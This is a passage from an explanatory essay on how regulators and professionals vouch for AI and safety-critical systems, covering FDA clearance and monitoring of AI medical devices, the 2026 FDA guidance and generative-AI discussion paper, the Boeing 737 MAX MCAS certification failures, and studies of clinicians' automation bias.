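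A company with no suitable predicate can ask for De Novo classification, in which the FDA judges the device on evidence about the device itself. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device, and later companies can use that device as their predicate. Premarket approval is the strictest route, and hardly any AI devices have needed it.

### How gaps pass down a chain

A device can be equivalent to the previous one but not to the first. Suppose a program catches 95% of brain bleeds on scans, and the FDA accepts a successor that catches 93%. If four more generations each lose two percentage points, the last program catches 85%. Each successor was close to its predicate, but a reviewer would probably have rejected the last one if they had compared it with the first.

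This drift is a risk, but researchers have not shown that it is common. Companies have commercial reasons to improve their products, and special controls can set requirements for every device of a given kind.

A more basic problem is that a company can prove its device is equivalent to an earlier one without showing that it helps patients, if nobody showed that the earlier device did. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices that did not use AI, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. Those original devices can't provide any evidence about how well an AI performs.

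Clearance also doesn't show that two devices agree. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, makes this point about rival products. If a hospital switches from one cleared program to another, a patient might seem to have got worse when only the software has changed.

### Changing a device after clearance

A clearance is useful only if it still applies to the version in use. Normally, a company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI because developers often want to retrain a model on new data.

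The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The company describes its intended changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make them later without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise, covers all three routes to market. A plan has three parts, set out in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*:

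- a description of the changes the company may make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under its plan. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The company also had to check that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular patient groups. Because the original targets still applied, small losses in performance could not add up over successive updates as they could in a chain of predicates.

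This is much better than the unannounced updates to consumer chatbots, although the manufacturer still runs the tests itself. Most AI devices have no such plan. Only 28 of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

### What evidence the public can see

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for all 691 AI-enabled devices and found that many left out basic facts. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and under 5% described the patients' demographics. Only 24% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, though some devices, such as those that sharpen images, don't diagnose anything, so they have none to report.

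Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If a device is right about 270 of 300 patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 93%. If only 60 of those patients have the disease and the device detects 54 of them, the plausible range for its true sensitivity is wider, from 80% to 95%. A sample of this size may be enough to rule out a bad device, but not to show which of two good ones is better.

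In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger evidence by searching for registered trials and published studies of every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices (of 1,357) |
| --- | --- |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 |
| Trial results posted on the public register | 12 |
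| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients | 3 |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, rather than an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology had the largest gap between cleared devices and devices tested in trials, with trials for 3 of its 1,059 devices.

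The review probably missed some trials, because it found them through links on the FDA's pages. One of its tables also counts four of the 34 as retrospective. The review doesn't show that these devices have almost no published research, since Lin and colleagues searched by device and manufacturer name and found at least one related peer-reviewed paper for 272 of their 691 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the FDA has monitoring information that the public cannot see, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that oversight was poor.

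Some devices don't need a trial that measures deaths. If doctors already know how to use an accurate measurement of a heart's volume, a study showing that the software measures it accurately may be enough. Such a study may not be enough for a program that flags suspicious spots on a scan, because the program could find more tumours and still lead mostly to unnecessary biopsies. Clearance may give a doctor warrant to believe that the program detects spots about as well as an older product, but not that using it will help her patients.

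### What recalls show

Recalls are another test of clearance because they reveal some of the faults that reviewers missed. A recall may remove a device from the market or only require a correction, such as a software fix.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. Of those events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

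A single device can have many recalls, which could make that figure misleading, but counting each device only once gives a similar picture. Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years were recalled in the first year.

Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, that would mean they recalled about 10% of those without it. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and period of FDA clearance.

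Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. Both studies used the FDA's list of AI devices as it stood in 2024, so they are not independent. The raw figures again favour devices with clinical evidence:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
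| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap shrinks a lot once Ren and colleagues account for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Devices with no information about a study had an estimated hazard of recall 1.39 times as high as devices with one, but the uncertainty range is 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Ren and colleagues still treat missing study information as a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher.

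Hardware may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this, while Lee and colleagues did not. Many recalls are unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a low battery, for scanners loud enough to damage hearing, and for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Three-quarters of the recalls they found involved software, but some of those were for ordinary bugs such as slow start-up and lost data.

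Problems of use, in which people don't use a device as its manufacturer expected, are more relevant to how people rely on AI. Ren and colleagues found reports of them for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, slightly more than for software faults (11) or wrong outputs (10). Testers can't find such problems by running software on stored scans.

Companies never recalled about 94% of the devices in one study and 95% in the other. This is good evidence that most cleared devices have no obvious, frequent faults, but weak evidence that they are accurate. A company recalls a device only if someone notices a problem. If a program missed 5% of tumours in testing but misses 8% in one hospital, the doctors there may never find out, because a scan with a missed tumour gets filed with the healthy ones. Recalls therefore depend on feedback, as users' own experience does, and feedback is poorest for the errors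 that matter most in diagnosis.

### Software that a clinician can check

Some medical software never needs clearance, because the law doesn't count it as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets them out. In short, the software must:

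1. not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace;
2. display or analyse medical information;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional;
4. be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion closely resembles the argument about institutional warrant. Congress left the checking to expert users if they can review the basis for the software's recommendations. Otherwise, the software is a device, and the FDA can require evidence before anyone sells it. Software for patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, because the third criterion covers only software for professionals.

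The criterion has two weaknesses. First, it concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can qualify even if busy clinicians never review its recommendations. Second, reviewing recommendations doesn't help clinicians catch cases the software missed, because those cases produce no recommendation to review. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite research finding that the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in more than half of US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

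### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria without first asking for public comment. The new guidance differs from the 2022 version in three main ways (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer rather than a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but it has not defined "clinically appropriate".

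The FDA previously treated a score for a patient's risk of a particular disease as a reason for regulation. It now gives examples of scores it will not regulate, such as one that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A prediction for the next 24 hours would still need FDA review.

**Disclosure.** Developers can describe the software's logic in more general terms, and should put the most useful information first to avoid overloading clinicians.

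Lawyers who advise the industry disagree about how far the FDA has loosened its oversight. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has read the exemption more broadly, and ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

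Much of this disagreement is about what to compare. The statute is the same, and software that analyses images or guides urgent decisions is still a device, so most of the AI products the FDA has cleared, which are in radiology, are unaffected. But for a company selling a risk score, it matters a great deal whether the product needs clearance. The FDA can also withdraw this leniency, because it has only chosen not to enforce the rules.

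The change on risk scores is the most questionable, because the scores are so hard to check. A doctor can see that the software used the right blood pressure, and she may agree that smoking matters. But if it gives her patient a 12% risk of a heart attack, she can't tell from anything she reads whether the true figure is 12% or 25%. As with confidence scores, someone has to compare the risk scores with what happened in many earlier cases. The FDA expects developers to validate their software, according to Cooley, but under the new policy no outsider has to look at the results before doctors start using the software.

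The disclosure change is easier to defend. Warren and colleagues found that people who saw a written explanation opened less of the underlying evidence, so more text doesn't always lead to more checking. A clinician needs information that lets her verify the recommendation for the patient in front of her, and a general description of the algorithm, however long, rarely provides that.

The guidance doesn't discuss AI specifically, even though the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. It also has no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers for patients.

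### A plan for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for comments on ideas it might adopt later. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules.

An official told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath. The official and Innolitics may simply disagree about what counts as a generative device.

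Generative AI is hard to fit into the FDA's existing system because people can type anything into it. The FDA usually expects companies to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical.

**The grid.** The FDA proposes judging risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to do something, to acting under supervision or entirely alone. The other is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples:

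| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that advises | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Saying whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Software that acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Tools for patients might count as riskier than the same tools for doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, which the FDA links to the independent-review criterion for decision support. The FDA also says that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make software less directive, so a company can't lower a product's risk rating with an on-screen disclaimer.

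**Competency assessment.** The FDA borrows its approach to testing from the way doctors qualify. Nobody tests a medical student on every case she might meet. Examiners test her knowledge and judgment on a sample, and then she practises under supervision. For software, the first stage would be a set of benchmarks covering up to ten abilities, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended use and admitting uncertainty. The second would be "clinical confirmation", which could take any of five forms:

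- running the software on records of real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs during real care but nobody sees its outputs;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- review of real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study.

Companies would have to test the finished product that users see, not just the model inside it. Chatbot models that did well alone have done badly with the public, and there have been disputes over whether testers used the same version as consumers. Testing the finished product would address both problems, but actors playing patients may still describe their symptoms more fully than real patients do.

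A good test score is weaker evidence of untested abilities in software than in doctors. Someone who passes a medical exam has probably learned a great deal that the exam didn't cover, because people who are good at some tasks tend to be good at related ones. Software can do well on hard questions but still fail on easy ones.

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might have to repeat the benchmarks regularly, or have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly favours this trade-off, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

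That is a good argument for monitoring after launch, but a weaker one for doing less beforehand. Suppose a product answers 10,000 patients' questions a week, 1% of its answers are dangerous, and clinicians review 100 random answers a week. They have a 37% chance of finding no dangerous answers in the first week. They need three weeks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then about 300 patients have received dangerous advice. Reviewing 300 answers before launch would have given the same chance of finding the problem without putting patients at risk. Monitoring is better at finding failures that appear only in real use, but substituting it for work before launch makes most sense where mistakes do little harm.

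The FDA is already trying a similar approach in its TEMPO pilot, which lets some companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI. But *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says that the FDA has been reluctant to accept later evidence in place of earlier evidence, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Some of the industry also opposes universal monitoring requirements. Without them, companies could bring devices to market with less evidence and not have to collect more afterwards.

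Companies that build on someone else's model face another risk, that its developer may change it without asking them. The FDA asks how these companies should detect such changes. It also suggests a voluntary file in which developers could give the agency confidential information about their models, though they may have little reason to take part.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* (2026), from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments that gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in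 2019 and that the main guidance followed only years later.

Covington also notes that the FDA leaves open which generative products count as devices. General-purpose chatbots currently fall outside its review, according to MedTech Dive. A company therefore needs the FDA's permission to sell software for diagnosing chest pain, but a person with chest pain can ask a chatbot that the FDA has never examined.

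## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Certification usually works in aviation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators, gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years.

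Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the model in March 2017. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional flight-control software that followed rules written by engineers, not AI, but the way the FAA approved it is relevant to AI.

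### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added the MCAS software to counter this. It used a sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a large movable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

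The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down. Pilots could correct this with their electric trim switches, but MCAS then reset, and if the reading was still falsely high, it pushed the nose down again. A review by the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues.

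*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes both crashes. The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and the pilots struggled against MCAS. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

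The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings shortly after the plane left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

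Users' experience can make a product safer only if it reaches other users. One Lion Air crew found a way to stop MCAS, but the next crew didn't know about it, even though airlines keep maintenance logs partly to pass on this kind of information.

### Why regulators delegate

The FAA delegated some of the MAX's certification to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to make certification findings on the FAA's behalf, so the members of Boeing's unit represented the FAA while employed by Boeing.

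Most aviation regulators delegate some of their work. The people who know a new aircraft best usually work for the company building it, and a regulator could hardly hire enough engineers to repeat their work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's unit for delegated certification work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of Boeing aircraft.

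The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and delegated more as the project went on. At first it kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff, but it later delegated those too.

The rules for modified aircraft also limited what anyone had to examine. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Reviewers of a derivative concentrate on what the manufacturer has changed and on the areas those changes affect. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, so the certification process did not treat them as needing reassessment. But a false reading from these sensors could now move the tail, whereas on the older 737 it had mainly set off misleading warnings.

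The FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices has a similar weakness. A product can be close to its predecessor in every respect that reviewers compare and still be dangerous because of how a new part interacts with an old one.

### How the approval fell behind the design

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed.

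The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several points at which people at Boeing knew something important about MCAS that the relevant FAA staff did not.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared this |
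| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training | A Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed to the plan, with no evidence of telling the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the redesign, and hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who allowed the removal did not know about the redesign |
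| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee representing the FAA raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation | The employee did not pass them on |

The trade publication AIN (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign but key certification engineers did not. FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after the first crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

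This mattered because test flights alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. Certification also depends on engineers working out in advance how each system could fail and what would follow. For MCAS, that analysis was out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had analysed failures using revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The review found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C. The reason was that Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case.

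Boeing also never examined what a single angle-of-attack sensor giving false readings could do on a plane with MCAS. Its analysis of sensor failures covered a worst case in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Because Boeing had already classed that case as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

The worst case can be far less likely than a slightly milder one. If each of the two sensors failed once in 100,000 flight hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. A failure of the one sensor that MCAS is using would be 100,000 times as common.

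Boeing also used a questionable discount when it calculated the risk. For an MCAS failure that it classed as "hazardous", it had to show a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the failure's probability by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range when the failure occurred. With that discount, a failure probability of one in 10,000 would be low enough. The review team thought the guidance behind the figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation.

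### The four-second assumption

Boeing accepted these risks largely because it expected pilots to deal with them. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Manufacturers had come to design aircraft on the assumption that ordinary pilots would respond as quickly. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

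The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the four seconds the guidance allows for a pilot to respond. The three-second reaction time dated back decades, to when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

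Boeing had its own evidence that the assumption was unsafe. In 2012, its test pilot took 10 seconds to respond, long enough for MCAS to move the stabilizer more than twice as far as it could in four. At least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned this result, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it, but the rules did not require Boeing to tell the agency.

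Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would fully correct the aircraft each time. But a crew with a 95% chance of correcting each activation in time has only a 36% chance of correcting 20 in a row, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts may become harder as the crew gets tired and more alarms sound.

The pilots did not know that this task existed, because the FAA had let Boeing take MCAS out of their manual. Boeing had a strong financial reason to minimize extra training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required it to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so this requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. The redesign and the removal from the manual happened on the same day, but the House investigators could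 not establish whether Boeing had coordinated them.

The cockpit displays did not make up for the missing information. The MAX was supposed to have an alert for when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the fleet the alert did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided to postpone the fix until 2020, and did not tell airlines until after the first crash. The manual Boeing gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked. A pilot who trusted the manual could have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the sensors agreed.

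Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came four months later, so telling users about a hazard was not enough. The instructions could also be hard to carry out. If pilots cut power to the stabilizer motor before returning the stabilizer to a safe position, they may have to turn a wheel by hand, which can take considerable force at high speed.

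The pilots were trained users, and both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Their experience could not make up for an unsafe design or for information Boeing had withheld from them.

### Whether delegation was to blame

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw an inherent conflict of interest in letting Boeing's employees represent the FAA, and described the agency's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture. It documented four cases in the MAX programme in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

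The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure, but it concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided that the regulator is sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. The review team believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

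The leading Republicans on the House committee gave a milder account. In a statement carried by AJOT, they stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Passengers can take little reassurance from this, since the FAA followed the process and still certified a dangerous aircraft.

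The evidence fits the joint review's explanation better than a simple case against delegation. One Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and one raised the concerns about false readings and repeated activation in 2016. Delegation had put people with the right knowledge in a position to notice the problems, but their warnings did not reach the regulator. The FAA itself, not Boeing's unit, approved removing MCAS from the manual, without knowing about the redesign.

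However, delegation helps explain why the warnings stayed inside Boeing. In its procedures, Boeing told members of its unit to try to settle problems internally before involving the FAA, and to submit a summary if they did talk to FAA engineers. An employee who fears for her career may keep quiet even if the law requires her to speak. A rule requiring disclosure therefore needs to come with protection for the people who disclose.

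Bringing all the work back inside the FAA would not guarantee independence either. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. A regulator needs enough experts of its own to question the manufacturer, and managers who will support those experts.

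It is less clear whether passengers had warrant for boarding the MAX. The safety record of certified airliners gave them good reason to expect a safe flight. But they had no institutional warrant for relying on MCAS, because no independent body had properly examined the version on board.

### The 2020 law and the FAA's decisions in 2026

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. Before the FAA can delegate findings on critical design features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. These provisions address the hidden redesign and the four-second assumption.

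The law also allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on employees who represent the FAA, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The old penalties were small by Boeing's standards. Boeing settled two such cases for $1.21 million, not much more than the discount it might have owed Southwest on a single aircraft.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that on 20 July 2026 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft as it leaves the factory and is separate from approval of the design, which covers every aircraft of that model.

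The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors took turns issuing some of the certificates, and over eight months they reached comparable findings. Comparing a delegate's results with the regulator's own is a good way to test delegation. But Boeing's staff presumably knew that the FAA was watching, so the agency will need to keep checking their work now that they have the job back.

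The comparison is also weak evidence of whether Boeing can be trusted to assess designs. Perfect factory inspections would not have prevented either crash, since MCAS was part of the design that the FAA had approved. Inspections might have found that the sensor alert didn't work, because the approved design required it to.

The FAA approved the design of the MAX 7, the smallest version, on 3 August 2026. It had required changes to the flight-control software, cockpit alerts and engine anti-ice system, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that requirements in the new legislation significantly prolonged the process.

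The FAA then approved the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, which include extra safety assessments and evaluations of how people use the aircraft. The MAX 10 also has an improved angle-of-attack system. Boeing flew nearly 1,000 test flights totalling more than 2,000 hours, but the new analysis requirements matter more because rare failures may not appear in that time.

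The MAX 10's approval set deadlines for upgrading other 737s. From October 2027, any newly certificated 737 must have a system for dealing with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing MAX aircraft must have these by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. The upgrades add to the protection from the corrected MCAS, which these aircraft already have.

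The rules for derivative aircraft may remain an underlying problem. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update those rules. The MAX 10 is itself a derivative of the 1967 design.

### What carries over to AI

A safety assessment can go out of date without anyone deciding to ignore it. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds by adding values to a table in the software, and concluded that the earlier analysis still held. AI companies change their products far more often, so a regulator can't let developers alone decide which changes are important enough to report.

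AI products also often depend on a person to catch mistakes, such as a doctor who reviews a recommendation or a user who sees a notice to check the answer. The MAX shows why a certifier should measure whether people actually catch them. The test should use ordinary users who are under realistic time pressure and don't know that an error is coming, because an expert looking for a known fault will do much better. If many users miss dangerous errors, the developer should have to change the product before relying on more training or warnings.

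AI regulators will probably have to delegate too, since developers have more staff and know more about their own models. If so, developers should have to hand over unfavourable internal results, and their safety staff need a direct, protected way to contact the regulator. The regulator also needs enough expertise to know what to ask for.

In other respects, aviation is an easier case. Investigators could trace how a false reading made MCAS move the stabilizer, and engineers could change the rule that caused it. When a neural network makes an error, engineers may not be able to identify the cause as precisely or be sure that a fix has removed it. Two angle-of-attack sensors are also more likely to fail independently than two AI models are, so comparing the sensors' readings is a better safeguard than comparing the models' outputs.

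Aviation regulators also learn about their worst mistakes quickly. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and several other countries had already done so. Missed diagnoses are rarely as visible as a crash, so regulators of AI can't rely on disasters to reveal failures and would need to look for them.

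## Professionals who stand between the AI and the public

Patients deal with a doctor, who may have consulted an AI, in a hospital that chose the software, and few deal with a regulator. Doctors and hospitals can be professional intermediaries, meaning licensed people or expert organisations that judge a tool on behalf of people who can't, and are accountable for that judgment. If they do this well, a patient can have warrant for relying on an AI she has never heard of.

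Intermediaries do two jobs that people often confuse: checking individual outputs, and choosing and monitoring the tool. A radiologist checks an output when reading a scan that an AI has marked, while a hospital committee picks the program, tries it on the hospital's own patients and switches it off if it gets worse. The radiologist may spot a false alarm without knowing how many tumours the program misses in a year, and the committee may know how many it misses but not on which scans. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association now gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI.

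### Doctors who get wrong advice

The US exemption for decision-support software assumes that clinicians can review an AI's recommendations and reject the bad ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that gives some reason to doubt this. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

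| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion for them was wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

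Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the mistakes had significantly lower diagnostic scores, according to NEJM Clinician.

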